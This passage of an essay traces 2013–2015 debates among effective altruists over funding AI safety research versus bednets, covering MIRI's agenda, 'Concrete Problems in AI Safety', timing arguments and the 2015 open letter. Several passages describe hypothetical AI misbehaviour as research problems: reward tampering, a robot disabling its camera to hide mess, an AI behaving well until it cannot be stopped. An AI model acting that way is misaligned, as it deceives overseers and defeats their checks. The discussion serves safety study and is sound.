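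Wildeford also asked whether you would pay $2 for a chance to win $100, knowing only that the odds were probably between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. He found this bet uninviting and thought donating to speculative causes was the same bet. By ordinary expected value, though, it is a good bet, because you break even at odds of 1 in 50. If every probability in that range is equally likely, the average is about 5.3%, so the ticket is worth $5.33. Refusing it looks like the dislike of unknown odds that he had just listed as a bias.

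Commenters added that people avoid lotteries because the seller sets the odds to make money. They thought buying shares in an untested technology company was a better comparison. But charities want donations and choose what to tell donors, so some of the suspicion people feel toward lottery sellers is reasonable toward charities too.

### What counts as proven

One commenter asked whether Wildeford's rule would have stopped people from funding GiveWell in its first years, when it had no track record. Another raised the search for asteroids that might hit Earth, which has fairly easy-to-see benefits but will never be tested in a randomised trial. Carl Shulman answered that astronomers had already found nearly all the largest asteroids, so donors had little left to fund. Wildeford agreed with Shulman, but said he had never meant that he would trust only randomised trials. He thought it quite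 possible that some work on existential risk was understood well enough to fund, though he didn't know which.

Even trials leave room for judgement. Bernadette Young, a doctor and co-founder of Giving What We Can, gave an example in 2015. An American trial found that treating severe infections to meet targets for measurements such as blood pressure cut deaths within 30 days by 16 percentage points. Other hospitals took over a decade to repeat the test, in three large trials that found no benefit. Doctors who followed the best available trial in the meantime would have put patients through invasive monitoring that didn't help. Most senior doctors had never adopted the method because the first result seemed implausible.

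Another reply was that the greatest successes all started out unproven. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine was the first vaccine of any kind, and by one count it has saved more than half a billion lives. This is a good objection to a rule against all unproven work, which would have excluded Jenner's. But it doesn't help a donor predict which unproven work will succeed, and it has the selection problem that Wildeford described, since few people remember the remedies that failed.

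Nate Soares, who took over MIRI in 2015, answered Wildeford's essay that year. He compared AI safety work to designing safe containment for nuclear reactors in 1942, while physicists were working on the bomb. With billions of dollars going into more capable AI, he thought it "fairly silly" to call work on its safety speculative. He also thought Wildeford had compared MIRI with the wrong things, because people are bad at deliberately changing society but good at mathematics. Claude Shannon created a theory of information and Andrey Kolmogorov a theory of probability, and both could tell as they worked whether their definitions captured what they wanted. Soares said that if one research group was unlikely to succeed, donors should fund several.

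The analogy supports the need for safety work better than it supports MIRI's methods. Physicists in 1942 knew what a chain reaction was and could measure one. MIRI was working on machines whose design nobody knew, so its mathematics could be correct and still not apply to those machines.

In the same discussion, Wildeford said he regretted calling causes "unproven". He had meant causes where people don't experiment or quickly find out whether they are right. He thought MIRI met this standard in some ways but fell short in others, and he was excited by AI Impacts, a project on forecasting AI.

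### The long-run effects of saving a life

Wildeford's critics also argued from his own premise. If the far future matters most, they said, a donor needs to know how bednets affect it, and nobody does. A child who survives malaria may grow up to have children, start a business or add to pollution, and the consequences continue for centuries. One commenter thought MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had made a better case for their effect on the far future than anyone had made for the Against Malaria Foundation. Another compared Wildeford to a shopper who buys the first television in the shop because he can see it, without checking for a better one elsewhere.

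Wildeford had conceded that the long-term impact of bednets was unclear. His position still makes sense if a donor has no idea whether funding bednets or AI safety would help or harm the far future, because the donor can then favor bednets for their known benefit to living children. But it fails if the donor thinks AI safety work is even slightly more likely to help the future than to harm it, and that the expected benefit outweighs the lives bednets save.

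He was also not persuaded by the suggestion that donors should strengthen society in general, for example through education or better academic research, and let future people deal with whatever comes. He agreed that this would help. But a donor still has to pay a particular organisation to do a particular thing, and the results may be as uncertain as MIRI's.

### Donations that buy information

Wildeford made an exception for donations that teach people which causes work. When donors know little about their options, it can be worth spending money to explore them before committing to the one that looks best. In 2013 he thought such opportunities were rare, because many promising groups didn't measure their results and others already had the money they needed. He said health charities also provide information, because donors can practise on easier problems before moving on to harder ones.

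He then wrote two follow-ups. In the first, he suggested ways to prove a speculative cause. In the second, he decided that looking for a level of proof had been a mistake, because there is no point at which a cause suddenly has enough evidence. He thought people should keep calculating expected values, as long as they distrusted their own figures and tried to measure results.

He also changed his mind about his own giving. Bednets already attracted a lot of money, so he would save his donations until he could spend them all on finding out what works. He now thought it wrong to ignore unproven causes, and said he didn't believe the Against Malaria Foundation was the best available choice. He had also underestimated the cost of evidence. After 22 randomised trials of bednets, a 23rd would need to answer a more specific question to be worth the money. He also came to value trial and error more,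 since a group learns from its ordinary work. This made it more worthwhile to fund speculative groups just to continue their work. He still expected the true impact of speculative causes to be much lower than their supporters claimed.

These changes made it much easier to justify a grant to MIRI, but someone still had to judge whether its work was good. Wildeford suggested reviews by outside experts. Muehlhauser agreed, if the experts worked through the arguments in detail. He said that if ten leading AI researchers spent two weeks on them and raised only weak objections, MIRI should become more confident. A reader complained that this sounded like a way to dismiss any review MIRI disliked. Muehlhauser did have an example of criticism that had worked. In 2012 Paul Christiano, who had just finished his undergraduate degree, argued so well against a very fast takeoff in AI abilities that Muehlhauser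 and Yudkowsky began to treat the question as open.

Another commenter suggested giving MIRI $150 million and waiting 15 to 20 years, which might well settle the question, but a bednet charity can find out within months whether people are using its nets.

Wildeford later moved into AI work. He co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*, and MATS's *Peter Wildeford* lists him as head of policy at the AI Policy Network. A reader of his 2013 essay later searched his posts for the point at which he changed his mind and couldn't find it.

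### Kaufman and Singer

Jeff Kaufman made a similar case for global poverty in a 2015 talk. He thought building the movement was the top priority, but that members should also do some direct good in the meantime, and that helping the global poor was the best way to do it. He placed existential risks along a continuum. Scientists understand asteroids well and governments pay to track them, so a donor can add little. Few people worked on AI risk, which made it more attractive, but he didn't see how anyone could know whether they were making progress. Researchers might decide that certain theorems would make AI safer, prove them, and win the respect of mathematicians, and their work would seem to be going well even if they had chosen the wrong theorems.

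This is the best answer to Soares's point about Kolmogorov. A mathematician gets quick feedback on whether a proof is correct, but none on whether an AI built decades later will make the theorem useful. It is also an objection to one kind of AI safety work, at a time when few AI systems were worth testing.

In *Revisiting why global poverty*, Kaufman reread the talk seven years later and was unhappy with how he had treated existential risk. He had become far more sceptical that governments could be relied on to handle such risks.

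Peter Singer, whose pond argument had inspired many of the movement's donors, also considered what people could do about a risk. In 2015 Dylan Matthews asked him which existential risk worried him most. Singer chose asteroids because he could see how to reduce the danger. People could find the ones on a collision course, then work out how to deflect them. He thought the best strategy against bioterrorism was harder to identify, and he said it was "very hard to see exactly, at this stage" what anyone could do about a takeover by AI. He did not say that such a takeover was impossible, and a convincing plan would change his answer.

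### A bednet donation and a research grant

A donor with $10,000 could save four lives with bednets, at the $2,500 per life given in Wildeford's essay. The donor could instead give the money to a $100 million programme of AI safety research. This comparison assumes that every dollar in the programme does equally well, and counts only the seven billion people alive at the time.

| Reduction in extinction risk from the whole programme | Expected lives saved by your $10,000 |
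|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 7,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70 |
| 1 in 175,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.07 |

The two gifts do equal good if the programme lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 175,000. The cost of saving a life with bednets hardly affects the choice. If it were $25,000, the break-even point would move to 1 in 1.75 million, a tenfold change, but informed people disagreed about the effect of research by much more than that.

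An error like the one in the deworming estimate would mean dividing the research figures by 100. The optimistic estimate would fall from 7,000 lives to 70, which is still far better than bednets, but the estimate of 70 lives would fall to 0.7, which is worse. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on how much the programme reduces the risk, which no trial could measure. The research might also have negative value, for example if it helped people build dangerous AI sooner.

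Counting future people strengthens the case for research. With Bostrom's cautious figure of 10^16 future lives, the programme needs to reduce the risk by only 1 in 250 billion to match the four lives that bednets save directly. But a donor who counts those future lives should also count any effect bednets have on humanity's long-run prospects, as Shulman had argued about vaccines.

### People alive now and people who may never exist

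Wildeford accepted that future people count, but others did not, or thought that people alive now had a stronger claim to help. Someone with either view could believe everything MIRI said about AI and still give to the poor.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live for a very long time. People who hold a person-affecting view reject this reasoning. They think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that people who are never born lose nothing, so for them extinction is terrible because of what it does to those who die.

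The view has awkward consequences. If a government uses up natural resources and leaves a poorer world, its policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist. None of them can complain of being worse off, because without the policy they would not have been born. Yet most people think the policy wronged someone. A strict version of the view also gives no reason to avoid having a child who would live only in agony. Defenders can make an exception for miserable lives, but they then need to explain why happy lives don't count in the same way.

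Even on a strict person-affecting view, preventing extinction could save billions of people who already exist, but the number depends on when a dangerous AI arrives. Most of them will still be alive in 30 years, and almost none in 120. If only a tenth are alive when it arrives, the research programme in the example must cut the risk by 1 in 17,500 to match bednets, ten times the earlier figure.

Some donors' reasons for preferring proven causes don't depend on the status of future people. They may think the worst-off should come first, or that rich countries owe the poor for past and present harm. They may also compare what each individual stands to gain instead of adding up the gains. If nets cost $5 each and two people sleep under each one, $10,000 protects 4,000 people and saves four of them, so each person's risk of death falls by 1 in 1,000. On the most optimistic line of the table,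 the same money given to research lowers everyone's risk by one in a million, which saves far more lives in total. But each person protected by a net has a claim 1,000 times stronger, so a donor who goes by the strongest individual claim should buy nets. The same donor would also have to turn down many ordinary safety measures, such as better road barriers, whenever the money could do more for one person in greater danger.

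## The objection that AI safety work was premature or intractable

Some critics were willing to fund research with uncertain results but thought it was too early to work on AI safety. They could mean that AGI was too far off to matter, that nobody could do useful work before knowing what AGI would look like, or that the available people and methods could not solve the problem. Each claim needs its own answer, because someone who expected AGI within ten years could still think that nobody knew enough to start.

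### Centuries away

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, November 2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people had seen real progress in one part of intelligence and assumed that the rest would soon follow. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples, could teach a machine to pick out pictures of cats, but the machine did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it did not want anything. Brooks considered the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his former company, perhaps the most independent robot in the world, yet it could not tell a person from any other obstacle.

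He did not expect faster computers to close the gap. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird, and that took new mathematics as well as more computing power. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, 30 more years of work would produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the objection its best-known form in February 2015. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle Mars and die of pollution there, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He also argued that people learn in a very different way from existing programs and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had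 been trained on practically every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people did. Ng said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he was more worried about jobs.

Both men had built AI systems for a living, so their doubts deserved some weight. But Brooks supported his view with a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts did no better than non-experts and people tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. He took this to show that everyone was guessing, which would make "centuries" a guess too. A donor who ignores AI because it is far off needs to be confident that it won't arrive soon, and surveys of AI researchers at the time gave median dates around the middle of this century. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI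 and mentions MIRI*, even a Less Wrong reader who agreed with most of the essay and thought safety research "probably mostly premature" would not rule out a breakthrough within 25 years.

The comparison with Mars also assumes that people will get plenty of warning. A Martian city would fill up slowly, and its residents could respond as the population grew. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a Less Wrong reader complained that Ng had assumed the point in dispute by picking a problem that would be absurd to work on now. According to another comment there, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, took a more moderate position. He thought human-level AI was not near, that it would raise important issues when it was, and that until then people should talk about it without acting. This is sensible if people can tell when human-level AI is getting close and still have enough time to prepare.

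### Before anyone knows the design

Ng also said that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. This objection is different from the claim that powerful AI was far off, and the best version of it came up in May 2015 among readers of the blogger Scott Alexander. Most of them accepted that humanity would eventually build AI powerful enough for human survival to depend on its goals, but they saw no point in working on the problem yet. By analogy, if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have told people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. That would have been reasonable advice at the time, but no help against a modern hacker.

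Alexander himself was only about 50% confident that research could already help and that people should start it. But he thought researchers could look for problems that would affect very broad classes of minds, whatever their design. He gave three examples:

- **Tampering with rewards.** Some people with electrodes in certain parts of their brains will press the button that stimulates them thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else. An AI that learns by seeking rewards might do something similar. If its reward were a count of cancers cured, it could set the count to the largest number its memory could hold, then take over other computers to store a larger one.
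- **Obeying absurd threats.** An AI that follows formal decision rules could fall for a Pascal's mugging, which was Yudkowsky's original worry.
- **Taking instructions literally.** An AI told to end world hunger could do so by killing everyone who is hungry.

Studying these problems requires knowing only that future AIs will probably learn from rewards or make decisions by formal rules. Turing, by contrast, would have needed to know about networks and operating systems that nobody had invented yet.

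Alexander also gave reasons not to wait for better information. Tests on weaker systems will be misleading if an AI behaves well only until people can no longer stop it, and a fast intelligence explosion would leave little time to learn from them. He added that intellectual problems often take longer than people expect. In 1956, leading AI researchers gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand language. Philosophers had been thinking about Pascal's wager for 345 years without finding a general solution.

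That last example can support either side. If nobody has solved the problem in 345 years, a few researchers may not solve it in the next 25 either. The example is a reason to start early only if progress is possible.

### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a July 2014 essay, Toby Ord separated work that is better done early from work that can wait, and agreed with much of the case for delay. He called the problem nearsightedness, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may find out later that another risk was more important, that policy would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research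 done later.

But other work loses value if people put it off. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, people should find out early, before it has trained many specialists. People should acquire skills early in their careers so they have more years to use them, and an organisation should fix its management early for the same reason. Early recruits can also bring in others. Some research has to happen in stages, like the floors of a skyscraper, so adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

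A simple example shows why growth matters so much. Suppose the danger arrives in 2044, a year of research just before then has a value of 1, and a researcher can contribute one year of work in 2014.

| What you do in 2014 | Value by 2044 |
|---|---|
| Research a specific problem, at a tenth of the later value | 0.1 |
| Earn a researcher's salary and invest it at 3% a year after inflation | 2.4 |
| Recruit one researcher, whose group then doubles every ten years | 8 |

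In the last row, one recruit becomes two people by 2024, four by 2034 and eight by 2044, and each of them does a year of research. Recruiting is then worth 80 times as much as doing the research yourself.

The result depends heavily on continued growth. If the group stops growing in 2024, the 8 becomes 2. If your recruit would have joined in 2024 without you, the group would have reached four by 2044 anyway, so you have added only four. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred later hours. If we count only the final year, as the table does, a group would have to grow by about 17% a year for three decades to achieve this. Ord expected growth to level off once the most easily interested people had joined, and he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

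Even someone who agreed with Ng about technical research had a reason to spend money on AI risk in 2014. Ord also made exceptions for early research that would show whether the risk was credible, win academic respect or help with fundraising. A movement that only recruited and had no research to show would struggle to keep going.

Ord's argument is simplest when people know roughly when the danger will come. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute considered what to do when they don't. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone thought the later period more likely, but if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each person's work counts for more.

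He assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. Suppose people will do 100 researcher-years of work if AI comes soon and 1,000 if it comes later. One more researcher-year increases the total by 1% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, so it is ten times as useful if AI comes soon.

Cotton-Barratt then asked colleagues for estimates. The median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that work aimed at the early period was 1.5 times as well directed because people could see what was needed, and that the later problem would get ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for the early period was about three times as valuable as work for the later one. In a second model, work done now attracts more work in future, as in Ord's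 growth argument. This gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, where 3 is the ratio of past work on the two problems, so work for the later period was about one and a half times as valuable.

These estimates came from eight people at most, and they varied enormously. Taking the lowest answer to every question in the first model gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt drew only the weak conclusion that the field was probably paying too little attention to scenarios in which AI came soon. He suggested this might be because someone who sees a 1% chance of AI coming soon must accept a 99% chance that their work will look like a waste of time afterwards, and few people want to spend 20 years on that. His models also assumed that AI safety was worth working on, so a donor could not use them to decide whether to choose it over bednets.

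### Whether anyone could solve it

Only a handful of people worked on AI safety in 2014. They had no AGI to experiment on, and their problem included old questions about values and rational choice, so someone could easily conclude that more money would achieve nothing.

Cotton-Barratt's assumption about difficulty partly answers the objection. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can solve the problem in advance. Otherwise, solving it might take anything from one researcher-year to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Doubling the total work from 100 to 200 researcher-years would then raise the chance of success by about 2.5 percentage points. So being very unsure how hard a problem is doesn't justify giving up on it. But this calculation assumes that all the work is relevant, which MIRI's critics doubted.

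In December 2014, MIRI tried to show what relevant work would look like. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure that the agent lets its programmers correct their mistakes. They argued that testing a system would not be enough. In one experiment, researchers used a program that mimics evolution to design a circuit to produce an oscillating signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The program had no intentions, so the example is a useful answer to Brooks, who thought a dangerous AI would need them.

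MIRI relied most on a comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a move does not follow from the position the way one step of a calculation follows from another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could search through a tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use Shannon's description to understand what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. MIRI wanted the same kind of description for an intelligent agent in the real world.

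Most of the agenda was therefore about ideal reasoning. One question was how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself, since the standard theory treats the two as separate. Another was how it should choose when playing against an exact copy of itself. The copy will do whatever the agent does, but an agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays it. MIRI also asked how an agent with limited time should reason about mathematical facts it can't yet prove, and how it could trust a more intelligent successor.

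The remaining topics were closer to what an outsider would call safety. They included how to make an agent accept correction and how it could learn human values from examples. If programmers label scenes of happy people as good, for instance, an AI might conclude that it should build many simple smiling robots. MIRI wanted the AI to notice what the examples left unclear and ask about it.

Soares and Fallenstein admitted that their work might be irrelevant, and called this a hazard of doing any work in advance. They thought the alternative was to try to produce all the theory at the last minute, and that people who preferred to wait were biased against wasted effort. They had chosen neglected topics on which they could make progress immediately. Jeff Kaufman objected the next year that researchers could make steady progress on the wrong theorems.

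One reader who enjoyed *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader had found even a primitive working prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety, and concluded that safety and capability had to develop together.

### An office cleaning robot

The agenda that took this approach came from people who were building AI. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Dario Amodei, who had been sceptical of such work in 2011, and his co-authors now listed five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today", and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

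- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nobody told it not to.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people don't have time to check every decision.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out different ways to mop, but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
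- **Changed surroundings.** The robot learned to clean in an office, and some of its habits are dangerous in a factory.

They considered possible solutions to the first problem and showed how each could fail. If the robot were penalized for any change to the room, it would try to stop everyone else from changing the room. The result could instead be compared with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The robot could also be penalized for having a lot of influence over its surroundings, but one standard measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives the robot very little influence, because the button has only two settings.

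Much of *Concrete Problems* overlapped with the earlier work. MIRI's agenda had asked how to give an AI a low impact on the world, and Alexander's AI that tampers with its cancer count is an example of reward hacking. But *Concrete Problems* had advantages with machine learning researchers. Its authors worked in the field and wrote in its vocabulary. It proposed experiments for each problem, so other researchers could try an idea, see it fail and publish the result. It also argued that invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines was unnecessary and led to imprecise speculation. Ng could have supported research on how to keep a robot from breaking vases while still believing that evil AI was centuries away.

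"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could persuade people without settling the dispute among effective altruists. A donor choosing between bednets and AI safety needs to know whether work on cleaning robots makes a catastrophe less likely. The paper gave a reason to think it might, which was that the same problems would probably become more important as AI systems became more capable and independent. It did not try to show that human extinction was at stake.

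MIRI was moving in the same direction. Taylor et al. (2016) set out a second MIRI agenda, with eight research areas for advanced systems based on machine learning, many of which it said already interested the wider field. MIRI presented the agenda to effective altruists at that year's EA Global conference. *Concrete Problems* remained influential, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) described the original list of problems as commonly cited. The later paper also compared three of the problems with real cases and argued that existing frameworks overlooked parts of what had gone wrong.

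### How the objection has aged

The claim that AGI was centuries away looks much less plausible now that chatbots and coding agents are in everyday use. Dylan Matthews, who criticised the movement's interest in AI as a journalist in 2015, now works for Coefficient Giving. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to take the technology so lightly. He had assumed that if AI were so important, more computer scientists, insurers and banks would be preparing for it. One commenter had considered a forecast of AGI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic, but now thought that even the AI safety community had been too pessimistic about the pace of progress.

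Ng's technical argument has not held up well either. Machines still need far more text than people do, but developers found they could build much more capable systems by training larger networks on more data. According to *What just happened?*, a critical history of AI safety research by a former OpenAI employee, AGI is now much closer even though nobody has learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

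This also weakens the claim that nobody could work on safety without knowing the design. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built with methods much like those they already had. This was the kind of bet on a particular design that Cotton-Barratt had suggested people might need to make in case AI came soon, and so far it looks like a good one. MIRI had tried to find theory that would apply to any design, and AI companies have made little use of that theory. The former OpenAI employee still hopes this kind of theory can make neural networks safe.

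Fast progress in AI may have made the early safety work urgent, but it does not show that the work did any good. One commenter on Matthews's essay pointed out that MIRI had existed for 25 years and said that, as an outsider, he couldn't name a breakthrough it had made. He also suspected that AI companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers don't want a product that nobody understands. Another commenter replied that effective altruists had helped to create and staff government AI safety institutes, independent testing organisations and training programmes for new researchers.

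The second commenter's examples fit Ord's predictions fairly well, since most involve building up the field. The careers Matthews described also fit. Chris Olah, whom he met at the 2015 conference, more or less founded the study of how neural networks work internally and later co-founded Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, later started the safety research group Redwood Research.

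But Ord's argument holds only if the people a movement recruits reduce the danger. *What just happened?* argues that many of them sped up AI instead. Amodei, Christiano and others at OpenAI worked on training language models with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Human raters preferred the answers of one model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. The method contributed to ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it, but *What just happened?* calls this hard to believe.

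Training models on human feedback is probably the clearest case of AI companies using something safety researchers produced, and it makes models more likely to do what people ask. But nobody knows how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of it, so nobody knows whether it reduced the risk overall. In the example with the recruits, moving the danger from 2044 to 2034 would leave four researchers to deal with it instead of eight.

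## Endorsements by scientists and technologists, 2014–2015

Brooks and Ng built AI systems for a living, and neither worried about one taking over the world. A donor who felt unable to judge the arguments could reasonably defer to them, as people usually do with specialists on technical questions. Scott Alexander recalled that when he first took an interest in AI risk, around 2007, most people told him to come back when somebody other than internet cranks believed in it. Karnofsky had also complained in 2012 that the Singularity Institute lacked impressive endorsements.

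Well-known people began to speak publicly about AI risk in 2014. Sceptics pointed out that the most famous of them were a physicist and two businessmen, and said that real AI researchers still weren't worried.

### The warnings of 2014

Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an op-ed in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, while the science fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. Russell, a Berkeley professor, had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and the other three were physicists. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that no law of physics prevents a machine from computing better than a brain, and that such a machine could keep improving its own design, as I. J. Good had realised. People would prepare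 if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, yet little serious research on AI's risks was going on outside non-profits such as the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston.

Hawking and his co-authors gave no probability of disaster and did not compare AI with other causes. They also had ties to the groups they named. Tegmark helped run the Future of Life Institute, and Hawking advised the Cambridge centre.

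Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that a machine that intelligent could have almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paper clips.

Yudkowsky and colleagues had already warned in 2010 that such a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, but they did so in a short paper published by their own institute. Bostrom was an Oxford professor writing for Oxford University Press, and he explained how each of many proposed safeguards could fail. He also discussed Karnofsky's tool AI, warning that a program which searches hard enough for solutions might find one its users never intended. He did not claim that a breakthrough was close, and he wrote in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

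Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). Americans couldn't buy the book until September, according to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). At MIT in October, Musk guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, suggested that governments should regulate it, and compared building it to "summoning the demon". The University of Georgia AI Institute's *Newsletter 2015* credited him with setting off most of the press coverage that followed.

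In December 2014, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates said in a Reddit question session in late January 2015 that he agreed with Musk. He added that he did not understand why some people weren't concerned (Fortune, 2015).

### The conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and people who worked on AI risk in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the participants, along with Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and the president of the main American association of AI researchers. The participants spent half a day each on jobs and the economy, law, and when human-level AI might arrive, and an afternoon on whether an intelligence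 explosion was "science or fiction". The organisers kept journalists out and barred anyone from repeating a speaker's remarks without permission. This probably made people more candid, but it also means outsiders can't check how far they agreed.

The open letter, which outsiders can check, appeared on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories that day, and more than 11,000 people eventually signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mainly called for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories added that this research was important and timely, and that some of it could start right away.

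The letter refers only to "potential pitfalls" and does not mention extinction, catastrophe or superintelligence. Part of it closely follows the op-ed of the previous May, including the statement that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. The letter omits the op-ed's warning that creating AI might be the last event in human history.

Most of the research topics in the accompanying list were also uncontroversial. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, 2015) began with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then turned to engineering problems, such as how to stop a robot vacuum cleaner from dumping out its dirt to collect it again.

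Russell, Dewey and Tegmark devoted a section of their paper to AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. They wrote that researchers disagreed widely about the chance of building it in the foreseeable future, but that few would confidently call the chance negligible. They cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. They argued that a non-negligible chance justified "a modest investment" in research, just as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance.

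This comparison falls far short of showing that AI risk should be the top cause. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. Insurance is then worth roughly $300 a year to the owner, or somewhat more to avoid the risk of ruin, because the insurer will pay if the house burns. Nobody could promise that AI safety research would work. If it had only a one in ten chance of helping, it would be like a policy that paid one claim in ten, which would be worth far less than $300 a year.

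A signatory could accept everything in the letter and still reject each of these claims:

- AI could cause human extinction.
- This is likely enough, and soon enough, to be one of the world's most serious problems.
- Research done now would noticeably reduce the danger.
- An extra donation to that research would do more good than the same money spent on bednets.

### Why people who disagreed could sign

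Many signatories rejected some of these claims. Thomas Dietterich, the association president who had attended the conference, told Oregon State University that the idea of machines trying to exterminate humans was more science fiction than fact. He worried mainly that complex algorithms in cars, rescue robots and weapons would sometimes fail, and he also expected people to use AI in cyberattacks. These concerns gave him good reasons to want the research that the letter asked for.

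Both founders of the AI company Vicarious had signed the letter by 11 January 2015. Later that month, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. The letter did not ask companies to do anything about superintelligence, so the founders were not being inconsistent.

Yann LeCun of Facebook and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville also signed. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and LeCun puts it at effectively zero, so the statement they both signed is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk.

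In May 2023, many leading researchers, though not LeCun, signed a much stronger statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Even this statement placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and did not rank the three for additional funding.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute on 15 January. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Siegel (2015) quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with them. The gift was about 20 times the Singularity Institute's annual spending as of early 2011.

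The Future of Life Institute invited researchers to compete for some of the money, and by the end of March it had about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, according to its report that month. It asked roughly the strongest quarter for full proposals. On 1 July it announced grants worth about $7 million to 37 teams, including nearly $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, and kept $4 million of Musk's gift for later.

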